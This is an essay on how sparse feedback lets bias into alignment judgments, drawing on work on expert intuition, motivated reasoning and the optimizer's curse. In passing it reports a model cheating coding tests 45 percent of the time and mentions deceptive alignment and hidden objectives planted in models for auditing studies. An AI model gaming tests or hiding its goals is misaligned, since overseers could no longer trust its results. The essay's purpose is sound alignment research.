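# How feedback sparsity determines where bias enters alignment judgments

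## What does it mean for a judgment to have sparse feedback?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. People in the field regularly make judgments, such as that one chatbot answer is better than another, that a model passed a safety test, that a pattern inside a neural network represents deception, or that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent. Evidence that could prove such a judgment wrong may arrive within minutes, years later, or never. Feedback sparsity is the degree to which a judgment lacks prompt, clear and independent evidence of whether it was right. One hypothesis is that bias enters alignment judgments mostly where feedback is sparsest.

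Some judgments are much easier to check than others. A programmer who wants to know whether a piece of code passes its tests can run them and find out in seconds. An evaluator may want to know whether a model that answers honestly today would stay honest if it were far more capable. No such model exists yet, and once one does, there may be no safe way to find out. Charlie Griffin, who works on alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that feedback on an outcome can be direct or safe, but often not both. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but they may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not carry over to people. Developers of an AI that is supposed to make money can move gradually from safe to direct feedback, starting with a virtual trading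 wallet and ending with a real one. The direct test of a superintelligent system's honesty would be to deploy it and see whether a catastrophe follows.

How bad this is depends partly on whether capability grows in small steps or jumps, which Griffin leaves open. Researchers can learn a good deal about the next model from the current one if the steps are small, but they may learn little if capability jumps.

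### Five ways for feedback to fall short

A judgment may have no check, meaning no observation that could show it to be wrong. Judgments about the honesty of a model that nobody has built can't be checked today. Other judgments can be checked, but only after a long time. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a new diet. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this does people good would take years. By then, the proposer has made many more judgments of the same sort without learning anything from the first.

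A check can also arrive on time but do little to distinguish right judgments from wrong ones. A forecaster who gives an event a 10 percent chance and sees that it doesn't happen has learned very little, because the outcome is also consistent with forecasts of 1 percent or 40 percent. It would take a long run of similar forecasts to tell which forecaster was more accurate.

The programmer wants code that works, and passing the tests is a measurable proxy for that. It is usually a good proxy, but it becomes less reliable under pressure to pass. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from Anthropic's documentation of its model Claude Opus 4.7, which tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time on coding tasks that had no honest solution. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, describes the general problem in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement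 Learning from Human Feedback*. The ground truth (the correct answer, established independently of the judgment being tested) exists, but researchers usually do not get it and build proxies instead.

Finally, the check on a judgment may depend on the judge. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on his ward would soon develop typhoid. He tested them by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself. His feedback was prompt, clear, and about exactly what he had predicted, but it was worthless because he was causing the outcome. An interpretability researcher runs a milder version of the same risk when they name a pattern inside a network and then pick the examples used to test that name.

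The typhoid case is also a reason not to add these shortcomings into a single score. The physician would have judged better with no feedback, so contaminated feedback can do more harm than none. A score based on how often judgments appear to be confirmed would still rate his very highly.

Wei lists properties to predict which tasks AI systems will learn most easily, and his list overlaps a good deal with the one above. He asks whether everyone agrees on what a good solution is, whether one can verify a solution in seconds, and how closely verification tracks real quality. His other two properties, that one can verify many solutions at once and rank them by how good they are, matter more for training a model than for trusting a person. He leaves out independence, perhaps because his typical checker is a short program with no stake in the answer. He also notes that people can make a task easier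 to verify by doing work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a set of test cases. Feedback sparsity therefore depends on both the task and how much of this work people have done.

### When experience produces skill

Kahneman and Klein discussed the typhoid case while examining when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had studied intuition's failures in experiments, and Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuition works. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to contain valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them, which means prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler likewise call for immediate, accurate feedback and a predictable task in their handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*.

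Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them can spot a dangerous infection in an infant before the blood test comes back positive. Their judgment hasn't been checked at that point, but it is still good because they have seen the outcomes of many earlier cases. Checks catch errors in the current judgment and also train the judge for the next one, so an unchecked judgment is much less worrying if it resembles hundreds that were checked.

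A stock trader learns within the day whether a share went up. Kahneman and Klein still expect no skill to develop from this fast, clear feedback, because any public information that predicted the price would already be reflected in it. Feedback sparsity affects the opportunity to learn, not whether there is anything to learn. Long-range forecasts about AI may suffer from both sparse feedback and a lack of learnable patterns.

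Expertise is also uneven within a single person. Auditors who are reliable on "hard" data such as accounts receivable may be much less reliable on signs of fraud. Kahneman suggests that this unevenness contributes to overconfidence. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts gain confidence from plentiful feedback on their short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term judgments is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". They carry this confidence into their long-term judgments without the matching skill. They can't detect the problem by introspection, because correct and faulty intuitions feel the same.

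### Kinds of research, kinds of task

Feedback is patchy in alignment research too. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. "Number-go-up" research is judged mainly by whether a clear metric improved. Some alignment work is like this, such as trying to lower the rate at which a model flatters its users. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, the questions are looser, such as whether an experiment was good or whether an interpretation fits the rest of the data, but experiments or mathematics still give regular feedback on the answers. He puts a lot of alignment work here, including experiments that test whether auditors can find an objective that researchers have hidden in a model.

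The remaining kind is conceptual research, where people think, argue and come to a view, and the process ends there. Carlsmith's standard cases are philosophy and futurism. In alignment, he lists threat models, overall strategies, and proposals that nobody can yet test. Research is conceptual in this sense when evaluators have no way to check it, however deep or shallow the thinking behind it. Einstein's relativity does not count, because it made predictions that others could test. Questions can also change category. Carlsmith mentions deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training for strategic reasons. People could once only argue about it, but as models improved, they could study it with experiments.

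A reader's comment on Carlsmith's essay objects that normal science relies heavily on conceptual judgment. The reader suspects that the experimenters in some of Carlsmith's examples are not measuring what they think they are, and that only conceptual work could identify which ones. This seems right, and it is a reason to assess feedback sparsity for each judgment rather than for a whole project. An experiment can give a clear, quick, repeatable number while almost nothing tests the abstract's claim about what that number means.

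In a paper on the danger of handing alignment research over to AI agents, Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, people can verify success and experts agree on the right answers. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may differ. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. The worrying fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed, which the paper calls hard-to-supervise tasks. One of its main examples is deciding what a set of honesty tests implies about a future model.

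The term "hard to supervise" is useful, but it cannot help test the hypothesis because its definition already includes bias. Finding that people are biased when they judge tasks with that label would therefore show nothing new. A fair test has to grade judgments by the checks behind them before looking at the errors.

### Bias, noise and motive

Those errors are of two kinds, noise and bias. Suppose an answer deserves 70 points out of 100 and two panels of five graders mark it. The first panel gives 55, 62, 70, 78 and 85. Individual graders miss by as much as 15 points, but their average is 70. This is noise, error that falls on both sides of the correct score and averages out. The second panel gives 78, 79, 80, 81 and 82, for an average of 80, which is 10 points too high. This is bias, error that leans in one direction on average, whatever its cause.

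A standard way to compare them is the mean squared error, which equals the square of the bias plus the variance (the noise):

- scattered panel: 0² + 115.6 = 115.6
- tight panel: 10² + 2 = 102

By this measure, graders from the two panels are about equally unreliable, but their errors need different remedies. Averaging n independent graders like the scattered ones divides the typical error by the square root of n, so a hundred of them would reduce it from about 10.8 points to about 1.1. The average of a hundred graders like the tight ones would still be 10 points too high.

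An onlooker who doesn't know that the correct mark is 70 sees one panel disagree widely and the other nearly agree, and will probably trust the second, even though its average is wrong. The onlooker can detect noise from the disagreement alone, but needs the true answer or some substitute for it to detect bias.

Noise in expert judgment can be large. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Lewis Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's decisions, and on new cases the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The models contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, so their advantage came from applying the same rule consistently.

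Bias doesn't require a motive. People who are first asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 will then estimate a much higher price than people who are first asked about $30,000. Kahneman and Klein expect a gap of up to $35,000. Nobody in such an experiment wants German cars to be expensive, but the higher number makes people think of Mercedes, while the lower one makes them think of Volkswagen.

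Motivated reasoning occurs when wanting a conclusion to be true makes a person more likely to believe it, usually without noticing. In *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026), Seth Herd, who studied the brain basis of cognitive bias before moving to alignment research in 2022, distinguishes it from confirmation bias, the wider tendency to favour beliefs one already holds. He describes motivated reasoning as one cause of confirmation bias and names three others: people start from different prior beliefs, discount evidence from sources they distrust, and prefer ideas that fit the rest of their picture of the world.

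These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. Herd cites a proof by Little (2025) that if an experimenter has only a proxy for people's motives, such as their political party, and doesn't know their prior beliefs, an agent with no motives and suitable priors would behave the same way. Better experimental designs can avoid this problem. Celniker and Ditto (2024) measured prior beliefs explicitly and found that preferences still separately affected how people rated a study's methods. In an experiment by Dawson and colleagues (2002), people chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. About 15 percent looked properly for disconfirming evidence in the ordinary case, compared with about 50 percent when the rule implied that they might die early. Herd concludes that much of confirmation bias is motivated, though not all of it, and he calls the direct evidence limited.

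### The hypothesis, and three things it could mean

Herd states the hypothesis as "Bias has more influence where there's less direct evidence". He believes this applies to alignment theory and predictions about AI's effects, and he adds both to Kahneman and Klein's list of domains where intuition works badly. He also estimates how small biases might multiply from one stage of thinking to the next. "Direct evidence" can mean evidence a person has while making a judgment or evidence that comes in afterwards. Feedback sparsity concerns the latter, which is easier to specify.

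Four areas of alignment work supply the test cases.

- In reward modelling, developers train a model on people's choices between answers and then use its scores to steer the training of another model. Some of those choices concern matters with an answer key, such as a sum, and others concern helpfulness or tone.
- In evaluation grading, a person or an automated judge (a language model that grades the output of AI systems) decides how well a model did on a test. *Benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that existing evaluations contain too few tasks that are hard to grade.
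- In interpretability, researchers look inside a neural network for features, internal patterns that seem to stand for something, and say what each one means. They can change a feature and watch what the model does, but no one has a list of the network's true contents to hold against the labels.
- In risk forecasting, people put dates and probabilities on what AI systems will be able to do and what harm they might cause. A forecast about next year's benchmark scores resolves next year, while a probability of human extinction gives survivors very little to learn from.

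The hypothesis could mean that areas with weaker checks have larger biases. People usually have this version in mind, and it is the hardest to test. There are only four areas, and they differ in their people, methods and stakes as well as in their checks. There is also no common scale for comparing a bias of ten grade points with a bias of five years in a forecast.

The claim could also be about judgments within one area. The same people, using the same methods, should then be more biased on questions whose answers are never checked than on questions whose answers are checked, much as Kahneman and Klein's auditors do worse on fraud than on receivables. This comparison holds far more constant, but it doesn't control for difficulty, because questions whose answers are known quickly also tend to be easier, and a person can do badly on a hard question for reasons unrelated to feedback. The best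 evidence would come from having people do the same task with and without feedback. It would count against the claim if the bias were the same in both conditions, or if people without feedback only made more scattered errors. The second result is possible because the definition of sparse feedback doesn't require errors to lean in one direction.

The most specific claim is that errors caused by wanting a conclusion grow as checks weaken. It could be false even if the other two are true. A reward model that gives higher scores to longer answers is biased, but that isn't evidence that anybody wanted longer answers to be better. In people, Herd reads the psychological literature as showing that motives have small effects on easy questions nobody feels strongly about, and larger effects on questions that are both complex and emotionally important. The big questions in alignment are both, so an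 experiment would have to vary what people want separately from what they can check to find out whether missing feedback increases the effect of motive.

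## How could missing feedback produce bias and not just uncertainty?

Someone with no evidence should be very unsure, but they will be biased only if something else pushes their errors in one direction. Suppose a grader has to mark a hundred answers in a language she can't read, and knows only what such answers usually score. Most of her marks will be wrong, but missing feedback alone won't make them too high or too low on average.

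At least four things could turn missing feedback into bias. The person making the judgment might start out favoring one answer, find some conclusions more comfortable than others, report only the best-looking of several options, or repeat a small bias at each stage of her thinking.

### A starting lean that nobody corrects

Suppose the grader's first impression of a model makes her mark its answers 20 points too high. She trusts this impression as much as she would trust ten checked answers. She then sees n real checks that are right on average, and she weighs everything properly. The lean that remains is

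d·w/(w + n)

where d is the starting lean and w is its weight, counted in observations. This is a weighted average, with w votes for a value that is d too high and n votes for the right one. If a single check typically misses by 30 points, her own uncertainty is 30/√(w + n).

| Checks (n) | Remaining lean | Her own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 9.5 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 6.7 points |
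| 90 | 2 points | 3.0 points |

Without checks, her error is about twice what she expects, because she is counting ten observations she never made. Experts who carry their confidence from short-term judgments into long-term ones have the same problem, since their w is larger than their experience justifies. With w at 100, ninety checks would only reduce the lean from 20 points to 10.5. Vague checks have a similar effect. If each is worth a tenth of a clear one, ninety count as nine, and the original grader's lean also falls only to 10.5 points.

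The formula also assumes that she takes each check at face value. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* describes a 2006 study by Taber and Lodge in which people with strong political beliefs and a lot of knowledge spent 25 to 50 percent longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to attack them. They had six or more disparaging thoughts about each one, and on average only about half a thought that strengthened the opposing case. A grader who treats unwelcome checks this way will need many more checks.

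If some researchers start 20 points too high and others 20 points too low, their average may still be accurate. The field as a whole is biased only if researchers share a bias, which seems likely where they had the same teachers, read the same things and joined for the same reasons. Checks shrink this shared bias and the differences between researchers by the same factor. Persistent disagreement may therefore mean that a question has rarely been checked, but it doesn't show which way the average is biased.

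### Comfort when accuracy earns nothing

An initial bias can point in any direction, so it doesn't explain why people would favour conclusions they like. Scott Alexander suggests an explanation in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, an agent does more of what turned out better than expected and less of what turned out worse. Someone who gets mauled in lion country should become less inclined to go there. But the visual system can't safely learn this way. Seeing a lion is unpleasant, so a visual system trained by reward would stop recognising lions. Alexander concludes that reward trains some parts of the brain and not others.

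Some tasks, such as opening a budgeting program, are actions that also determine what a person finds out. People who suspect they are behind on their taxes often put off opening it. Alexander speculates that if reward had even a small influence on this kind of thinking, it could teach someone not to check. Judging whether a political program succeeded involves many such decisions, including which sources to read and whether to accept an excuse.

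The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Valence & Beliefs*, describes the same loophole, which is that people choose where to look for evidence. Wanting a wallet to be full of cash doesn't make anyone believe it is, because they can look inside. But someone who wants to believe that socialists are violent can search for news about violent socialists and read the top fifty stories, and will then sincerely believe it.

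Byrnes also explains why people rarely look for flaws in their own plans. A designer imagining how her design might fail has to keep an unpleasant thought in mind, so she will be inclined to stop at the slightest excuse. Companies often give the job to a separate "red team" for this reason, because its members want to find the failure. A researcher looking for reasons why her own safety test might be worthless has the same inclination to stop early.

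Feedback gives people a reason to be accurate. Byrnes points out that few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, since they get wet if they are wrong. False political beliefs seldom harm the believer so directly. In *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*, a reader who trained monkeys for neuroscience experiments suggests that a thought gets attention in proportion to its probability of being right times its value if right. On abstract questions, where people get no clear feedback on the probability, he expects attention to depend mostly on the value.

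The psychologist Francesco Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, has a formal model of this trade-off. In it, the mind unconsciously estimates how likely each hypothesis is, then adopts the one with the highest expected value. Here is a simplified version. An evaluator is deciding whether an AI model is safe, and the evidence makes this likely with probability p. Being right is worth r, and believing that the model is safe brings comfort c whether or not it's true. Believing "safe" is then worth p·r + c, while believing "unsafe" is worth (1 − p)·r. The evaluator will believe the model is safe if

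p > 1/2 − c/(2r)

With c = 2 and r = 10, the threshold is 40 percent, so comfort decides only fairly close cases. But being right may be worth less if nobody is likely to find out who was right. If r drops to 2.5, the threshold falls to 10 percent, and if r drops below 2, the evaluator will believe the model is safe whatever the evidence. These numbers are invented, but Rigoli argues more generally that a stronger motive to be accurate reduces the influence of preferences.

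In this model, comfort produces bias only if it comes from holding the belief. An evaluator who only hopes that the AI is safe will be pleased if it is, whatever she believed beforehand, so her hope adds equally to the value of believing it safe and believing it unsafe, and cancels out. This fits the evidence that Rigoli reviews, which is mixed on whether people overestimate the chance of things they want.

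He finds more consistent support for the effect of unequal costs. In a 2009 experiment by Harris and colleagues, participants estimated the chance that a child in an orchard would pick a poisonous apple. They gave higher estimates when the father could act on their answer by building a fence. (They may have exaggerated on purpose to get the fence built, in which case their beliefs were not biased.)

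Safety researchers could become too worried because missing a danger is usually worse than raising a false alarm. Anxiety could have the same effect. Byrnes gives the example of a parent who imagines one disaster after another when a child is late home, without wanting any of them to be true. An account that allows errors in both directions can be made to fit almost any result afterwards, so a fair test would have to establish people's motives before looking at their errors.

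Missing feedback alone isn't enough to bias a judgment toward the comfortable answer. The judgment also has to leave room for interpretation. In his reply to comments, Alexander imagines holding Bitcoin until retirement and checking the price every day. A green arrow makes him feel rich and a red one makes him feel poor, and because he never sells, he faces no final consequence for a mistake. He still doesn't start seeing red arrows as green. Similarly, a researcher who wants a high score won't misread 43 percent as 93 percent, but she has much more freedom in deciding whether 43 percent is reassuring.

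All this is theory, and there are rival versions. *Why Motivated Reasoning?* proposes that a short-sighted planner in the brain tricks a more far-sighted one, as when someone playing a computer game late at night decides that this turn isn't a natural stopping point. A reader objects that gamblers overrate their lottery tickets without any obvious short-term benefit, unless the belief itself is the benefit. Another commenter suggests that the brain guesses which thoughts will prove rewarding, and that these guesses are corrected only when something proves them wrong, which is rare on questions such as how hard alignment is. The accounts agree on that point, and experiments that add or remove feedback can test it.

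### Picking the best-looking option

A researcher with no preference can still reach a biased result. Suppose she has ten possible explanations for a pattern inside a neural network, scores each one and reports the best. Each score is as likely to be too high as too low. But an explanation is more likely to come first if its score is too high, so the winning score is probably an overestimate. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people choose this way, they should expect the option they pick to turn out worse than they estimated, even if all their estimates are unbiased.

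Let q be the spread (standard deviation) of the explanations' true quality, and s the spread of her errors. If both follow a normal distribution and are independent, her scores have a spread of √(q² + s²). The best of k scores will be above the average by this spread times m, the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten draws, m is about 1.54. Errors account for a share s²/(q² + s²) of the variance in the scores, and on average for the same share of the winner's lead. She therefore overrates the winner by

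m·s²/√(q² + s²)

With k = 10 and q = 1:

| Spread of her errors (s) | Winner's score above average | Winner's true quality above average | Overrated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 0.69 | 2.75 |

Making her errors four times as large makes the bias eight times as large. *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from Smith and Winkler's paper in which three options are all worth zero and the errors have a spread of 1. The formula reproduces their result, that the best-looking option appears to be worth 0.85. In a correction to their simulations, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

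The researcher is right to pick the top scorer. Even with the larger errors, it is 0.69 better than average, and she has no better way to choose. But she is wrong to treat its score as accurate. To correct the score, she can multiply its lead over the average by q²/(q² + s²), which is one fifth when s = 2 and reduces the lead from 3.44 to 0.69. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind. To make one, she needs to know how large her errors are, which is hard to find out without checking some of her scores against the truth. Feedback can therefore help her both to reduce her errors and to estimate how much to adjust for those that remain.

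Picking the option that looks best also favours the options people have checked least. If half of the ten explanations have typical errors of 0.5 and the other half have typical errors of 2, the winner will usually come from the second half, even if both halves are equally good. A field that promotes its most impressive-looking results will therefore promote too many poorly checked ones. This is perhaps the most direct way sparse feedback produces bias, and it only requires people to compare options and report the best.

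Motives can make the bias worse. Herd warns that people may stop thinking about a question when they reach an answer they like. Each step of their reasoning may be correct, but stopping at that point still favours the answers they like.

### Small biases that multiply

Herd suspects that small biases multiply into large ones. A person frames a question and selects, evaluates and remembers evidence. The person's own biases and other people's can affect each of these four steps, which makes eight influences. Herd assigns each influence a Bayes factor, a number that multiplies the odds of the conclusion the person already favours. A factor of 1 means no bias.

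| Influence | Very careful thinker | Typical thinker | Echo chamber | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.5 | guess |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.5 | meta-analysis for 1.9 |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.4 | studies for 1.12 and 1.4 |
| Remembering evidence | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.2 | a few mixed studies |
| Social: framing | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.5 | guess |
| Social: selecting | 1.1 | 2 | 4 | guess |
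| Social: evaluating | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.4 | rough guess from a few studies |
| Social: remembering | 1.02 | 1.1 | 1.2 | guess |
| Total | 1.55 | 9.01 | 63.5 | |

The typical thinker's four personal factors multiply to 1.25 × 1.9 × 1.12 × 1.1 = 2.93, and the four social ones to 1.25 × 2 × 1.12 × 1.1 = 3.08. Their product is 9.01, as in Herd's table. If a fair reading of the evidence gives a claim a 50 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, this person would see odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Herd then reduces the totals because the biases won't all push the same way. After that reduction, a claim that deserves 50 percent gets 58 percent from the very careful thinker, 69 percent from roughly his idea of an average scientist, 86 percent from the typical thinker and 97 percent from the echo chamber.

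Much of this is guesswork, as Herd says repeatedly. He calls the framing factors a "pure wild guess" and says the same of how the biases vary between types of people. His figure for the very careful thinker, about a third of the typical effects, is also a guess. He assumes that social influences are about as large as personal ones. The best-supported number is the 1.9 for selecting evidence, which comes from a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues of how much people prefer material that agrees with them.

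Framing could matter a great deal, even though nobody has measured its effect here. Herd compares two estimates of the risk from AI. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that all have to happen for a disaster, and arrived at about 5 percent. Nate Soares listed three conditions that all have to hold for things to go well, and put the risk above 90 percent. Moderate guesses are enough to produce such a gap. Six steps at 60 percent each give a 5 percent chance of disaster, while three conditions at 45 percent each give a 9 percent chance of success. (These are not the two authors' own inputs.)

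Herd describes the correction for biases that push in different directions as multiplying the total by 0.7. That can't be right, because someone with no bias would have a total of 1, which would become 0.7, a bias against their own view. The figures in his table follow a more sensible rule, which applies the 0.7 only to the amount above 1, so 9.01 becomes 6.6.

But biases that multiply should also be able to cancel, as when one stage doubles the odds and the next halves them. Suppose each stage pushes towards the favoured view 85 percent of the time and away from it 15 percent of the time. Its average push is 0.7 of its full strength on a logarithmic scale, so the typical thinker's total multiplier on the odds falls from 9.01 to 9.01 to the power of 0.7, or about 4.7. The typical thinker ends up at 82 percent and the echo chamber at 95 percent, while the very careful thinker stays at 58 percent.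 Cancellation lowers the higher estimates somewhat, but the effects are still large.

A more serious problem is that the stages may not multiply at all, because their factors may partly measure the same thing. In Taber and Lodge's study, people rated opposing arguments as weak after calling to mind many objections to them, so the bias in evaluation already included a bias in memory. Multiplying the two would count the memory bias twice. Simon and Read, in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, go further and explain confirmation bias, the halo effect, motivated reasoning and several other biases by one process, the mind's search for a coherent picture. If that's correct, eight factors may be far too many. With only the four personal factors and no correction, the typical thinker would reach 75 percent and the echo chamber 86 percent.

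The largest factor, 1.9, also comes from a study of which articles people choose, and the nearly two-to-one preference for agreeable articles that Hart and colleagues measured doesn't translate into a Bayes factor of 1.9. Suppose every article doubles the odds of the side it supports. Someone who reads two for and one against ends up with odds of 2 to 1, but someone who reads twenty for and ten against ends up with about 1,000 to 1. A reader who remembers how she chose the articles could discount them and avoid most of the bias. So 1.9 could be much too high or much too low. This matters because the two selection factors account for about 60 percent of the typical thinker's total on a logarithmic scale.

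The percentages therefore deserve little trust, though it seems right that repeated biases can add up. Compounding only enlarges an existing bias. If the stages pushed people in random directions, their views would become more extreme, but not all on one side. The shared direction must come from something else, such as an initial leaning or a preference for a comfortable conclusion.

Feedback can interrupt this process. If the typical thinker were given a balanced set of evidence, and both selection factors fell to 1, the uncorrected total would drop from 9.01 to 2.37 and the belief from 90 percent to 70 percent. Long chains of reasoning without intermediate checks should therefore be the most prone to bias, and much alignment theory consists of such chains. Herd notes, though, that elaborate conclusions also offer more opportunities to encounter outside evidence.

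### Feedback on the wrong thing

So far the checks have been right on average. Often they measure a proxy, and plentiful feedback on a proxy can make a judge worse. If the checks are off by b, the lean after n of them is

(d·w + b·n)/(w + n)

Suppose a grader starts with no lean (d = 0, w = 10) and receives ninety checks from an answer key that is 15 points too generous. She ends up grading 13.5 points too high, while her uncertainty falls from 9.5 points to 3. She is now both more wrong and more confident than she was before any feedback. More checks of the same kind would only bring her error closer to 15 points.

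Some parts of alignment research get a lot of feedback, but bias can enter there too. This is a strong objection to the idea that bias enters mostly where feedback is sparse. Carlsmith thinks empirical alignment research is unusually well placed compared with biology or neuroscience, because researchers have such good access to the inside of their models and can run experiments at computer speed. This lets them correct mistakes quickly, but if their measure is flawed, it also lets them converge quickly on the wrong answer.

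The reader who objected to Carlsmith's account of normal science gave the example of trying to find out how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. As far as he could tell, the shorter figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical clears from the gap between cells, on the assumption that reabsorption removes it. He thinks most of it drifts away instead, which would mean the experiment didn't measure reabsorption time.

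He then imagines "Emma the Empirical Fundamentalist", who trusts only what she can test. Emma repeats both experiments and gets the same two numbers. She tries other methods, and most of them agree on 10 milliseconds, but she keeps getting the 1 millisecond result too. She decides that biology is messy and that measurements depend on context. She can't learn from repeating the experiments that one of them rests on a false assumption, because to find that out she has to ask what it actually measures.

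Carlsmith accepts that coming up with this explanation takes conceptual thinking. But once someone has suggested that the chemical drifts away, others can probably test it, which is what matters for his categories. For example, they could block reabsorption with a drug and see whether the gap clears just as fast.

The reader wasn't satisfied, because he can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, but not its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other fields have much the same difficulty getting good suggestions out of AI systems, at least if the AI isn't deliberately withholding them. That is a fair answer to Carlsmith's question of whether alignment research is harder to automate than other research. It is less reassuring about bias, since a problem that other sciences share can still distort alignment research.

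Both have a point. Experiments can correct an assumption once someone questions it, but a steady supply of results gives researchers little reason to do so. It is also unpleasant for them to think that their measure is worthless, so they may be slow to pursue that thought, for the reasons Byrnes gives.

One could defend the hypothesis by saying that feedback on a proxy isn't really feedback on the judgment. That is reasonable for Emma, who could learn little about reabsorption from her clearance times. But people need to assess the proxy before they look for bias, by comparing it with the truth where the truth is available. For the grader, ninety more marks from the generous answer key would be less useful than a few from an independently checked key.

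## How can bias be measured where the truth is unknown?

Measuring an error means comparing a judgment with the right answer. If nobody has the right answer, the error goes unrecorded, so the judgments that people check least may also have the cleanest records. Here are two invented teams that make 1,000 judgments each:

| | Coding team | Forecasting team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgments | 50 | 300 |
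| Share of errors that anyone finds | 90% | 5% |
| Known errors | 45 | 15 |

The forecasting team is wrong six times as often, but counting only known mistakes would make it look three times as reliable. Dividing each team's known errors by the share of its errors that were found would give the real total, but neither team's records contain that share. Ranking the four areas of alignment work by their number of documented biases would have the same problem, because a long list of known biases in reward models may mean only that reward models are easy to test.

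Researchers can sometimes find out the truth for some of the judgments and hope that the rest are similar. They can also change something that shouldn't matter to an accurate judge, such as which answer would please her, and see whether her judgments change.

### Getting the truth for some cases

Researchers can check some judgments by waiting for the outcome. Montgomery and Lee (2021), in *Expert and novice sensitivity to environmental regularities in predicting NFL games*, studied how experts and novices predict American football games. The results are soon known, so researchers can compare how often people pick home teams, or teams with better records, with how often those teams win.

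A few outcomes are rarely enough to show that a forecaster is biased. Suppose the events that a forecaster calls 10 percent likely happen 20 percent of the time. Out of 36 such events, she expects about four to happen, and about seven do. But an accurate forecaster would also see seven or more by chance about one time in sixteen. Questions that resolve soon may also differ from those that don't, so a good record of predicting next year's benchmark scores is weak evidence that someone's estimate of extinction risk is accurate.

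Experimenters can measure bias without waiting for the truth to emerge by building the right answer into the case themselves, a method known as planted truth. For example, they can tell participants that a message is right 75 percent of the time. Someone who thought a claim 50 percent likely should then move to 75 percent if the message supports it, and to 25 percent if the message contradicts it. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, review studies of this kind and report that people generally move in the right direction, but not by the right amount. They also cite Exley and Kessler (2024), who found that people make basic addition errors when those errors lead to more pleasant beliefs. Alignment researchers use planted truth when they train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask auditors to find it.

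Planted errors can also show how many real errors go unnoticed. If someone slips 40 errors into the forecasting team's work and its reviewers catch two, they are finding about 5 percent. At that rate, their 15 known errors suggest a total of about 300 real ones. This estimate is very rough, because catching two out of 40 is also consistent with a total anywhere from about 90 to a thousand.

This method also assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. People can only plant flaws they have thought of, and reviewers who suspect a test may look harder than usual. Little and Nunnari similarly object that messages with a stated accuracy are unlike the political information people meet in real life.

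### Giving people a motive at random

Comparing judgments with the truth can reveal that errors lean one way, but it doesn't explain why. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, count this among three basic questions the field has left open. The obvious experiment is to make a randomly chosen group of people want a conclusion. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, writes that most scholars now think a test has to manipulate the motive itself, but argues that nobody studying partisanship has yet done so cleanly.

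Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, had 44 Cornell students answer a questionnaire about their emotions, on which almost everyone scored clearly high or low in "emotional lability". They then told some students that scientists suspected a link between low lability and early death, and told others the same about high lability. Each student saw four cards, each representing one person in a supposed study of monks and rabbis. The visible sides read "low lability", "high lability", "early death" and "late death". The back of each card gave the other fact about that person, either their lability or whether they died early or late.

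The students had to pick the two cards that would test whether everyone with low (or high) lability had died early. For the low version, the right cards are "low lability" and "late death", because only a person with low lability who died late would disprove the rule. Most people overlook the "late death" card. Of the 24 students whose type the rule linked to early death, 11 (46 percent) picked the right pair, compared with 2 of the other 20 (10 percent). The students' answers determined their type, but chance determined which rule they tested, and so whether it linked their type to early death. Neither type nor rule alone made a significant difference. The sample was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, with a rough 95 percent interval for the gap of 12 to 60 percentage points.

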